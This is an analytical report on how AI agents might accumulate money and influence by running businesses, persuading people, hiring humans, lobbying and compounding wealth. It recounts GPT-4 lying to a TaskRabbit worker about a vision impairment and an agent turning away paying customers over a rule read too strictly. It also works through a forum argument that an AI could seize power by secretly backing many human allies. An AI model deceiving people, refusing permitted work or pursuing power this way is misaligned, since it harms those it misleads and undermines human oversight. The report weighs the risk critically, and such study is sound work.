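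Bottleneck Labs then gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that after 72 hours none had earned anything, and that together they had spent about $360 on purchases and used about $2,800 of model time. Almost every agent chose to pause for most of the test, one of them for more than 40 hours in a row. Agents need no rest, but they can stop working when they run out of ideas.

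A larger experiment in December 2026 produced some sales. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each founded five businesses with $1,000 apiece. Faisal (2026) explains in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business had a bank account, a debit card, a website and email, and could start further agents. The rules banned unsolicited messages to strangers and required each business to deliver within 24 hours and offer something that customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

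All 15 businesses lost money over the 77 hours. Together they made 12 sales worth $826 and lost $2,742, not counting the cost of running the models. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, because it spent very little and sold nothing. It also turned away paying customers because it interpreted the delivery rule too strictly. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales, mostly of energy reports for builders and printed programmes for funerals, and lost $203 per business. Gemini 4 Neon made one sale and lost $256 per business.

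Fable ranked behind eleven other models in the simulated test but was the only one that sold steadily to real customers. Five businesses per model over three days is a small sample, and the 30 November start may have favoured Christmas products. Still, the contrast is a reason to be cautious about predicting real profits from simulated ones.

Fable was closer to breaking even than its losses suggest. Its five businesses spent about $1,711 and took in $698. All the sales came through Google advertisements, and 1.7 per cent of Fable's clicks led to a purchase, compared with about 4 per cent for a typical business run by people. At 4 per cent, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640. By this calculation, a moderately better sales page would have closed most of the gap, before counting the cost of fulfilling the extra orders and paying for the model.

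### Starting thousands at once

People's start-ups often fail too. According to long-running figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, about a fifth of new businesses close within a year, about half within five years and about two thirds within ten. Some of these closures are sales or retirements, so the figures slightly overstate failure.

An agent's owner could tolerate a much higher failure rate than a human founder could. A founder may lose years of work and their savings, whereas the 15 businesses in Andon Labs' experiment lost an average of $183 each. If a failed attempt costs $183 and a success is worth $50,000, the owner breaks even when about one attempt in 270 succeeds. Adding model fees of $400 per attempt raises the required rate to about one in 86. People would rarely try a plan with such odds themselves, because no one has time for 86 attempts.

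But copying a business multiplies its losses as well as its profits. Ten thousand businesses like those 15 would have lost about $1.8 million in little more than three days. A sensible owner runs a few as experiments while the average attempt loses money, and has a reason to start as many as possible once the average attempt makes money. The number of firms that agents run could therefore grow very suddenly, after years of experiments that looked like failures.

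The average would fall as the number of businesses grew. A town needs only so many funeral programmes, and a second business that prints them mostly takes customers from the first. Google sells advertisements by auction, so ten thousand agents bidding for the same searches would also raise each other's costs. The Arena scores fell with only three agents at one location.

Copies tend to make the same choice, which could crowd them into the same markets. At least three of the 15 businesses, Santa Picked Up, Tacky & Bright and Jolly Take, had names that suggest Christmas. An owner could assign each copy a different industry and town, but the best opportunities would then start to run out.

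Shared lessons could raise the average again. If one agent learns that a supplier delivers late, its owner can add that to every other agent's instructions the same day. A chain of shops run by people spreads such lessons more slowly, through training and manuals. General rules, such as checking the cost before offering a discount, should transfer well, and Project Vend's second phase suggests that they help. Knowledge of what people buy on one street in San Francisco is much less useful in Stockholm.

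What agents learn at work does not automatically carry over to the next model, either. A developer has to train the next model on it, and a new version may be worse at the job. Claude Opus 5.5 earned 17 per cent less on the vending test than Opus 5 had two months earlier, though scores vary a lot between runs, so part of that drop may be chance. An owner who switched ten thousand shops to a new model overnight would risk worse performance in all of them at once.

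The most convincing successes so far combine AI with a human founder. Maor Shlomo, an Israeli programmer, started Base44, a service that builds apps from written descriptions, and relied heavily on AI to write its code. The website company Wix bought it for about $80 million in June 2025, when it was about six months old and had eight employees and some 250,000 users. Shlomo had already co-founded a much larger software company. He knew what to build, and he found many of his first users by writing about the project online, where people who liked it told others.

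## Persuading and recruiting people

An AI agent with larger ambitions than Shlomo's would need more from people than recommendations. Persuading them can mean three things. The agent might shift someone's opinion, so that they agree a little more with a policy. It might get someone to act once, for instance by signing a petition. Or it might gain a loyal collaborator who keeps working for its aims for years, even when that requires sacrifices and other people argue against it.

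Most experiments on AI persuasion measure opinions, some measure single actions, and none of the large ones measures loyalty. A person who moves from 40 to 50 on a scale of agreement gives up nothing and can move back the next day. A collaborator has to turn down better offers and keep secrets, and has plenty of time to reconsider. Persuading someone in a ten-minute chat is therefore weak evidence that a model could keep a collaborator.

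### Shifting opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025) reports the largest experiments, in which 19 language models talked with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinions by almost 12 points compared with the control group. In a follow-up to one of the experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

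In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people in three elections to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Among more than 2,000 participants before the 2024 US presidential election, the models moved opposing voters by roughly two to four points out of 100. In Canada and Poland the shift was about 10 points. These effects were larger than those usually found for video adverts, and about a third of the effect remained after a month, according to the paper's *Peer Review File*. However, the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so Nature Asia cautions that the results may not carry over to real campaigns.

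Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested whether personal data make a debater more persuasive. They had 900 Americans debate either another person or GPT-4, and gave some opponents basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political leaning. Participants who debated GPT-4 with these facts had 81 per cent higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent's side than those who debated a person without them. An increase of that size would turn an even chance of agreeing more into a 64 per cent chance. But the confidence interval for the increase ran from 26 to 161 per cent, and the researchers measured views only straight after the debate, so they could not tell whether the change lasted. In the much larger British experiments, personal information added less than half a point on average.

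The amount of information in the conversation mattered more. Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. Petrova (2025) reports in *AI can change political opinions* that the election chatbots lost more than half their persuasive power when they could not use facts.

The added claims were often wrong. When Hackenburg and colleagues told GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points, with about 30 per cent of its claims inaccurate. Falsehood itself did not seem to help, since telling a model to invent facts made it less accurate but no more persuasive.

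A bigger model gives its owner only a small lead in persuasion. The same team estimated that using ten times as much computing for training would add about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The team also trained a program to choose the most persuasive of several possible replies. When this program chose its replies, a model small enough to run on a laptop did at least as well as the older version of GPT-4o.

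Researchers still disagree about whether conversation itself helps to persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues found it 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word written message. But *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which long conversations and tailored messages did no better than a single basic argument.

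### Models against expert persuaders

Small effects could still be valuable if people cannot match them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000.

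| Persuader | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Online workers who had done best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 12.9 |

The models' advantage came mostly from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while a model wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers made models write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the models did no better than the coached debaters. So an agent's speed can help even when the other person reads and answers at a normal human pace, because the agent can fit more into each reply.

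Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had made things up.

Five to ten months later, the effects had also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 for the models and from 7.3 to 0.4 for the human persuaders. An agent that talks to the same people every week might sustain its effect, but nobody knows yet whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

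### Getting people to act

A change of opinion poorly predicts whether someone will act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Compared with a neutral chat, talking with a persuasive model raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

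The combinations of model and instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects across all 15 combinations was 0.05. Of eight approaches in the second experiment, concentrating on information about the issue changed opinions most and gained the fewest signatures. Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. An agent may therefore mobilise existing sympathisers more easily than it turns opponents into activists.

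The comparison with human experts included one test of behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average gift by 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

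Signing a petition takes a minute, and the donors were giving away money they had only just received. These results support the view that an agent could collect many small favours, but they leave open whether it could get the same person to take a serious risk or to help again the next year.

### Reaching an audience

One model can hold millions of conversations at once, but only with people who choose to take part. The experiments paid participants about £12 an hour, or around £2.80 for a typical 14-minute conversation with an expert or a model. A real campaign usually has to interrupt people who are busy with something else.

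Suppose a campaign messages ten million people and 2 per cent stay for a full conversation. If those 200,000 people move by 12.9 points, the average shift across everyone contacted is 0.26 points. If the effect fades as it did in the experiment, the average shift is 0.04 points some months later. The response rate is invented, but the calculation shows how much the result depends on keeping people's attention. Doubling the response rate would double the average shift, whereas replacing a coached champion debater with a model would increase it by about a third.

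Opponents can use the same models. If two campaigns reach the same voters with equally persuasive agents, much of the effect cancels out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that model suppliers might then gain the most influence, because they can decide which positions their models argue for.

Some real-world evidence comes from covert influence campaigns. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes two campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, whose operators used ChatGPT until OpenAI banned their accounts.

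The Russian operators ran a supposed research organisation in Latin America and mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that they used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread far enough to draw official denials. In Peru, the operators said they had sent schools a fake official email telling them to hold events that mentioned a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press.

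The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million followers on Facebook. They used ChatGPT to polish the articles and draft the emails to editors. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies.

OpenAI rates the impact of such campaigns on a scale from 1 to 6. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the Russian campaign rated 5, higher than any the company had disrupted before. The Iranian articles rated 4 and the comments 2. These ratings describe how far a message spread, which is easier to establish than whether it changed anyone's mind. The operators' reports are poor evidence of persuasion, because the operators took credit for events they had nothing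 to do with.

Writing more was not enough to win other campaigns a large audience either. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) found no evidence that a Chinese campaign against American data centres had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an elaborate operation that reached relatively small audiences. Michigan Public (2024) quoted Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, as saying that AI increases the volume of material but does not solve the problem of distributing it.

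That has largely held since. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years, and those that got material into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. But the most successful campaigns may be among those OpenAI has missed. AI can also help with distribution indirectly. Darren Linvill, who studies online propaganda at Clemson University, thought AI had made the Iranian articles authentic enough for legitimate outlets to accept them.

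### Paying for help

An agent with money can get a lot of help without changing anyone's mind. Agents have already hired shop and café staff, and they can also pay people to do single tasks. In a safety test before GPT-4's release in 2023, the model, with some help from researchers, asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep robots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model said it had a vision impairment.

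Since February 2026 the website RentAHuman has let agents hire people directly. People list their skills and hourly rates, and an agent can book them through software for errands such as collecting a parcel or attending a meeting. Early press reports described far more people offering their time than agents offering work.

Human labour is expensive compared with what AI agents have earned so far. A thousand full-time workers at $30 an hour cost about $60 million a year. To make that much profit in a year, GPT-6 Sol would have to run more than 4,000 of its simulated vending machines, even if every machine made as much as the first.

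Pay also secures only limited cooperation. Employees can refuse an order, leave for a higher wage or tell the police what they have seen. People will sometimes work for an employer whose aims they would reject, as the Russian research organisation's local staff apparently did. According to OpenAI, they did their research in good faith without knowing who was behind it. This was possible only because the work looked harmless. A helper has to know much more about the purpose of a task if it is plainly illegal or requires using judgement on the employer's behalf.

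### Backing many ambitious people

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that an AI could gain power without winning over whole populations. In the debate that led to the post, the author's friend compared power to an efficient market, where others notice and resist anyone who gains too much. The author replied that people such as Lenin and Napoleon had taken over countries anyway, so an AI could do it through a human ally. The AI could back many ambitious people at once and give more help to those who make progress.

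The author thinks this answers the objection that dictators succeeded by luck. Most candidates would fail, but the AI needs only one to succeed and can wait years for a crisis. The author expects a superintelligence to have much faster routes to power and offers this one as a minimum.

The arithmetic is partly on the author's side. If each of *n* people has an independent chance *p* of taking power, the chance that at least one does is

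1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 1,000 people each have a one in 100,000 chance of coming to rule a country, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1 per cent. If the AI's help makes each person ten times as likely to succeed, that combined chance rises to almost 10 per cent. In reality the chances are not independent, because candidates in the same country would compete and only one can rule it.

A large group is also hard to keep secret, because the small risks from each ally add up. Even if each of 1,000 allies has only a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing the arrangement, somebody probably will. The AI could instead support people openly, as political donors do, but then rivals and journalists could respond early.

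The author thinks an AI could easily find human allies, and cites users who developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots and damaged their own lives for an AI's supposed cause. These cases show that some adults will make sacrifices for an AI. The author concedes that such people are probably more mentally ill than average, and people in such a crisis would struggle to win an election or run a ministry.

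Healthy users have shown loyalty too. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users who had grown attached to it protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026 despite further protests. These users had spent months with the model and were asking to keep something they enjoyed, which is very different from carrying out somebody else's plan.

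Some readers of the post doubted that AI would soon become superhuman at persuasion, arguing that evolution has made people good at it. The experiments with champion debaters weaken this objection for text conversations between strangers. They provide little evidence about the skills of a cult leader, who, as one reader noted, relies on more than arguments.

The weakest premise is that an ally who succeeds would stay an ally. Choosing people who make progress favors the ambitious and skilled, and they need a backer less once they have taken over a country. Franz von Papen helped make Hitler chancellor in January 1933, expecting to control him. Within 18 months Hitler's men had murdered two of Papen's closest associates. An investor who backs many start-ups in the same way owns shares that a court will protect, but a politician's backer has only a secret promise that the politician can break.

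Backing an ambitious outsider has sometimes worked when both sides temporarily wanted the same thing. Germany let Lenin cross its territory in April 1917, and less than a year later his government signed the peace Germany wanted. Lenin's government renounced the treaty as soon as Germany lost the war.

An AI might keep more influence over the new ruler if the ruler depended on it every day, for example to run the administration or watch for plots. The author suggests that AI surveillance would make subordinates easier to control. But a ruler who can get equally good agents from another supplier can change sides.

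The post also proposes a much shorter list of targets: the heads of AI companies, whose models write software used almost everywhere and talk to nearly a billion people. Persuading one of them would not require a mass following, but it would mean changing the mind of someone who knows the subject well and whose staff, directors and investors are watching. In the 2026 experiments, the models' advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less.

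One reader expected persuasive AI to spread power out, because many more people could compete for it. The same reader saw that the owners of the most expensive hardware might instead gain far more power than everyone else.

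## Lobbying and public comment at very large volume

An actor who wants a law changed has to win over a few dozen officials rather than a whole population. Lobbying means influencing these officials on a principal's behalf. AI agents could do much of this work cheaply and send officials far more letters than people ever have, but officials would have no more time to read them.

### The steps of a lobbying campaign

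Suppose a maker of home batteries wants a state to give its customers a tax credit. Its lobbyists find out which committee handles taxes and ask the members most likely to support the credit for meetings. They bring estimates of what the credit would cost and how many jobs it would create in each member's district. If a member is interested, they offer draft wording, because legislators' offices rarely have time to write a tax provision from scratch. They also recruit allies, such as builders and electricians, and donate to campaigns where the law allows it. Then they wait for a large tax bill that is likely to pass and that a friendly member can attach the credit to.

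| Step | What cheap labour speeds up | What stays scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Finding the right official, preparing for the meeting | The official's time and trust |
| Information | Reading bills, estimating costs, answering questions overnight | A reputation for accurate figures |
| Drafting | Writing and revising legal text | A legislator willing to sponsor it |
| Coalition | Finding possible allies and writing to them | Allies willing to risk their own standing |
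| Money | Choosing candidates, organising fundraisers | The money itself, and legal limits on donations |
| Timing | Following every bill and hearing at once | A place on the agenda, and enough votes |

Hall and Deardorff argued in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that lobbyists mainly help legislators who already agree with them, by doing research and other work that those legislators' offices lack the resources to do. If so, AI agents could supply much of what lobbyists offer.

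Other research suggests that clients also pay a lot for access. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, the lobbyists' revenue fell by about 24 per cent, although they knew as much about policy as before. In an experiment by Kalla and Broockman (2016), a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. The member of Congress or the chief of staff attended about five times as often when the office learned that the visitors were donors.

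AI agents can't increase the number of meetings that members of Congress have time to hold. If each of the 535 members spent ten hours a week on half-hour meetings for 40 weeks a year, they could hold 428,000 meetings in total. If a million agents each asked for one, the wait would be longer.

### What money and effort buy

In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 randomly chosen issues in Washington over four years and interviewed more than 300 people involved. The side with more money and staff was only slightly more likely to get its way. On about 60 per cent of the issues, policy had not changed at all by the end. Rich and poor groups often worked on the same side. Existing law already reflected the successes of earlier lobbyists, so groups spent much of their money defending it.

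Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder asked in 2003 why there is so little money in US politics. Candidates, parties and other groups spent about $3 billion on the 2000 elections, while the federal government was spending almost $2 trillion a year. If donations reliably bought policy, companies would have given much more, yet their political committees usually gave candidates far less than the law allowed. In about three quarters of the studies reviewed, donations had no clear effect on how members of Congress voted. The researchers concluded that most donors give because they enjoy taking part in politics.

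Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009), by contrast, found that 93 companies saved roughly $220 in tax for every dollar they spent lobbying for one provision. The provision, part of a 2004 US law, let companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25 per cent instead of 35 per cent. The companies had spent about $283 million on lobbying and saved about $62.5 billion.

All three findings can be true. The $220 comes from a campaign that succeeded, and most campaigns fail. Let *G* be the gain if the provision passes, *S* the cost of lobbying for it, and Δ*p* the amount by which lobbying raises the chance that it passes. Then

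expected gain per dollar = Δ*p* × *G*/*S*.

With *G*/*S* = 220, lobbying pays for itself if it raises the chance of winning by 0.45 percentage points, and it returns $11 per dollar spent if it raises the chance by 5 points. Yet in a study of 98 issues, a 5-point effect would change the outcome of only about five, too few to distinguish from luck. Lobbying can therefore be very profitable on average even if resources barely predict who wins.

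Companies don't spend more partly because a high average return doesn't mean the next dollar will earn as much. Once a senator has heard the case and read the draft, a second team of lobbyists adds little. Companies can also benefit from each other's lobbying without paying for it. More than 800 used the 2004 tax break. And Ansolabehere and his co-authors studied campaign donations, which are only one part of what lobbyists offer.

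Cheap labour would reduce *S* and make more campaigns worthwhile, but only up to a point. If research and drafting make up half the cost of a campaign, and agents do them for almost nothing, the return per dollar roughly doubles. The other half, spent on well-connected people and donations, then limits further improvement, much as slow steps limit the overall speedup in Amdahl's formula.

### Machine-written letters to legislators

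The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators could tell machine-written letters from real ones. As they explain in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues in 2020, and GPT-3, an early language model, wrote new letters based on them. A program sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators.

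Legislators answered the machine's emails only about two percentage points less often than the students'. Reply rates were nearly the same on gun control and health, while the gap was about four points on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. Some legislators noticed mistakes, such as a "Rebecca Johnson" who described herself as a single father. Today's models would rarely make such a mistake.

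A reply is weak evidence of influence, because an office can thank a constituent and then ignore the letter, and the experiment did not measure votes. Each legislator also received only about five emails, so the experiment tested whether a single machine-written letter is credible. It did not test what an office does when 10,000 arrive in a week.

### Millions of comments

US agencies have more experience with very large volumes of messages. Before adopting a rule, an agency usually has to publish a draft, invite public comments and consider any relevant points they raise.

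In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies spent $4.2 million to generate more than 8.5 million comments, about 50 cents each. On the other side, a 19-year-old student used software to submit 7.7 million comments under invented names.

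The fakes were crude. According to Brookings, only 6 per cent of the comments were unique, and seven texts accounted for 38 per cent of the total. The FCC repealed net neutrality that December, but its chairman had announced that aim before the comments arrived. New York eventually fined several firms that had supplied fake comments. Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023) criticised the fines as far too small.

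Comment volumes were already rising before language models became common. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, counted the comments on proposed rules published on the federal website regulations.gov. The average rose from about 46,000 a year in 2000–2007 to 279,000 in 2008–2015 and 1.52 million in 2016–2025. A few controversial rules attract most of the comments.

The case that most resembles successful mass persuasion is in Southern California, where the region's air quality board voted 7–5 in June 2025 against rules meant to shift sales from gas heaters to electric ones. The board had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten. A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the comments to CiviClick, a firm that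 advertises an "AI-powered" platform for political campaigns. Agency insiders told the newspaper that the comments had almost certainly influenced the decision.

It is unclear whether AI wrote the 20,000 comments. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive denied using AI in this campaign. The agency contacted 172 of the supposed senders and received five replies. Two confirmed their letters and three knew nothing about theirs, but five replies are too few to estimate how many of the comments were fake. CiviClick said it had approached more than half a million people, so if all the comments were genuine, about 4 per cent of them wrote to the board.

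The board also faced opposition from almost 40 local governments and 100 business and community groups, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. The vote was decided by a margin of two, so the emails may have mattered, but nobody can separate their effect from that of the other pressure.

A campaign can fake public support without AI. In August 2026, Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* summarised a Bloomberg investigation of nearly 12,000 comments that favoured a proposed rule on retirement savings. The comments followed five templates, and some used the names of dead people. More than 30,000 comments opposed the rule.

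Until September 2026, anyone could raise a proposal's comment count without even using a template. The comment form on regulations.gov asked how many people a submission represented and accepted any number up to 999,999. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe testing this on a land-management rule, whose count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. An aircraft maintenance order showed 656,575 comments received, but the agency had posted four. Journalists had reported 500,000 comments on another rule, when the true figure was nearer 165,000.

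### How institutions ration attention

An agency's simplest protection is to ignore how many comments it receives. US law requires agencies to consider the arguments in comments, but not how many people make them. In *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, recommended software that groups identical letters. It also suggested that agencies post one example of each and use tests to check that commenters are human. The Environmental Protection Agency already posts one letter to represent thousands. Marcum and Haddad found that a 2026 rule on waterways received 121,798 comments, of which 2,095 were posted.

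Language models can word every letter differently, which makes software that looks for matching text less effective. But an agency can use the same models to sort letters by argument. If a million differently worded letters make the same five points, the agency has only five points to answer.

Elected officials are more vulnerable because they care how many voters are angry. They can turn to polls and public meetings instead of letters, as Kreps and Kriner suggest. This would make fake letters less useful, but it would also hurt real constituents who have no other way to reach their representative.

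Several legislatures have tried to exclude machines directly. The *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require agencies to check as far as possible that a human submitted each comment, and to label mass campaigns. California has gone further. KALW (2026) reported that the sponsor of the state's new law asked how an office could find three or four real people among 30,000 automated comments within 48 hours. Under the law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), AI systems do not count as members of the public who may comment or request records, and people may not knowingly use AI to pretend that a person took part. Individuals may still use AI to help them participate, as long as the volume is roughly what a person would normally produce.

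That exception matters because AI also helps people who have a real complaint. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) described a British service, Objector, that searches planning applications for grounds to object and writes the letters and speeches. Its founders had spent hundreds of hours fighting one application near their home. Two civil-liberties groups opposed California's bill, arguing that it would make participation harder and do little to prevent fraud.

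### A conference that doubled in size

Academic conferences face a similar problem, and their numbers are easier to interpret because each submission is a separate paper that someone has to judge. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, received about 800 papers in each of the past two years. AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, so the committee set new rules for 2027. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the main rules are that authors may submit at most five papers each, their names and papers are public, and every paper needs a video in which an author explains it.

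STOC's *Author Video Instructions* asks for a video of 20 to 30 minutes with the author visible. The committee treats a paper without a video as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. Authors may use AI to prepare their slides but must give the talk themselves.

Submissions to STOC still doubled. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 papers, and the conference's public list showed 1,665 in November 2026. Some may have dropped out at the video deadline, and nobody knows how many there would have been without the rules. At three reviews per paper, the committee's 99 members would have to provide or arrange about 50 reviews each, compared with 24 for 800 papers. Submissions to the artificial intelligence conference ICLR tripled, from 20,000 to 60,000, even though it had limited authors to 20 papers each and newcomers to one.

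These caps limit the number of papers per author but not the number of authors. Someone with 10,000 copies of a model could write thousands of papers, but would need hundreds of real people to sign them and explain them on camera. A lobbying campaign also has to recruit real people if officials insist on hearing from identifiable constituents, and recruiting is slower and more expensive than producing text.

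### Where AI labour helps most

AI labour would probably help lobbyists most with information, drafting and monitoring, especially on obscure issues. A controversial rule already attracts reporters, organised opponents and thousands of letters, so one more letter adds almost nothing. But most rules get little attention, and a single well-researched comment may be the only detailed argument officials see. An agent could write one for every rule that affects the company it works for, which few companies could afford to do with human staff.

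Good comments also have legal force, because US courts reviewing a challenged rule expect the agency to have answered every comment that raised a significant issue. An agency that receives 5,000 distinct technical objections and spends two hours on each needs about five full-time employees for a year. Its own AI tools can shorten that work, but officials remain responsible for the answers. Agents could therefore be particularly good at delaying rules, which helps principals who benefit from current law.

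Legislators accept drafts from outsiders too. A 2019 investigation by USA Today and its partners found that over eight years, US state legislators had introduced at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from interest groups' model bills, and more than 2,100 had become law. Agents could adapt a draft to each state's existing law and follow its progress every day. But a legislator still has to introduce each bill, and can withdraw support at any time if they find it embarrassing.

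Opponents can use agents to watch the same obscure bills, which would remove part of the advantage. The advantage would last longest where opponents have no organisation to run such agents. For example, a tax break may save one company $10 million and cost ten million taxpayers a dollar each, so no taxpayer has much reason to object. Lobbyists have long benefited from such cases, and cheap agent labour would let them pursue many that are now too small to justify their fees.

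## How small advantages compound, and what stops them

A tax break worth $10 million a year is small for a large company, but the company can invest the savings and earn a little more the next year. The claim that ordinary plans are enough relies heavily on this kind of growth. An actor's edge is how far its rate of return or growth exceeds everyone else's, and even a slight edge makes an enormous difference to wealth if it lasts long enough.

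### How long an edge takes to matter

Let *W* be one actor's wealth and *V* the wealth of everybody else together. Suppose *V* grows at a continuous rate *g* a year and *W* at *g* + *δ*, where *δ* (delta) is the edge. A continuous rate compounds at every moment rather than once a year, so 0.1 corresponds to 10.5 per cent a year. After *t* years the ratio *W*/*V* has grown by a factor of *e*^(*δt*), whatever the value of *g*. If *s* is the actor's share of all wealth, *W*/*V* equals *s*/(1 − *s*), so

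ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)) = ln(*s*₀/(1 − *s*₀)) + *δt*,

where *s*₀ is the share at the start. The left side rises by *δ* each year and reaches zero when the actor owns half of everything.

Suppose an actor has $100 million in a world with about $500 trillion. The wealth bands in UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* (2026) add up to $518 trillion of personal wealth in 56 markets. UBS estimates that these markets hold more than 92 per cent of the world's wealth, so the world total is probably a little under $560 trillion. Using $560 trillion instead of $500 trillion would add about one year to the longest time in the table.

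| Edge *δ* | Growth relative to others in a year | Years to own 1% | Years to own 10% | Years to own half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 108 | 132 | 154 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 22 | 26 | 31 |
| 2.3 | 10 times | 4.7 | 5.8 | 6.7 |

Doubling the edge halves the wait, while starting with ten times as much money shortens it by only 2.3/*δ* years, or 23 years at *δ* = 0.1. At any constant edge, the actor owns less than 1 per cent of the world's wealth for the first 70 per cent of the time it takes to reach half, so it looks unimportant for most of the wait.

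### How large lasting edges have been

Bessembinder (2026), in *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets*, examined 29,754 American shares from 1926 to 2025. The tobacco company Altria had the highest total return, at 16.5 per cent a year compared with 10.1 per cent for the whole market. A dollar in Altria became $4.4 million, while a dollar in the market became about $15,000. Yet Altria's edge over the market was only about 0.057 a year. At that rate, $100 million would need some 270 years to become half the world's wealth. Altria was also picked with hindsight, and only an investor who reinvested every dividend in it would have earned that return.

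Over shorter periods a few companies have done far better. Bessembinder measured how much more each company's shareholders gained than they would have from Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government. Half of the $91 trillion total came from 46 of the 29,081 companies. The median share lost 6.9 per cent over its time on the market, and 59 per cent of companies left their shareholders worse off than Treasury bills would have. The gains have also become more concentrated. Between 2017 and 2025, 13 companies produced half of them, and the chip designer Nvidia alone added about $4.5 trillion.

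That is nearly 1 per cent of the world's personal wealth from one company in nine years, selling a product that customers wanted. But the money went to so many shareholders that no single one controlled it. An investor who wanted most of it would have had to recognise Nvidia early. Morrow (2026), in *46 firms accounted for half the wealth generated by the stock market*, quotes Bessembinder as saying that finding such shares afterwards is very different from finding them in advance.

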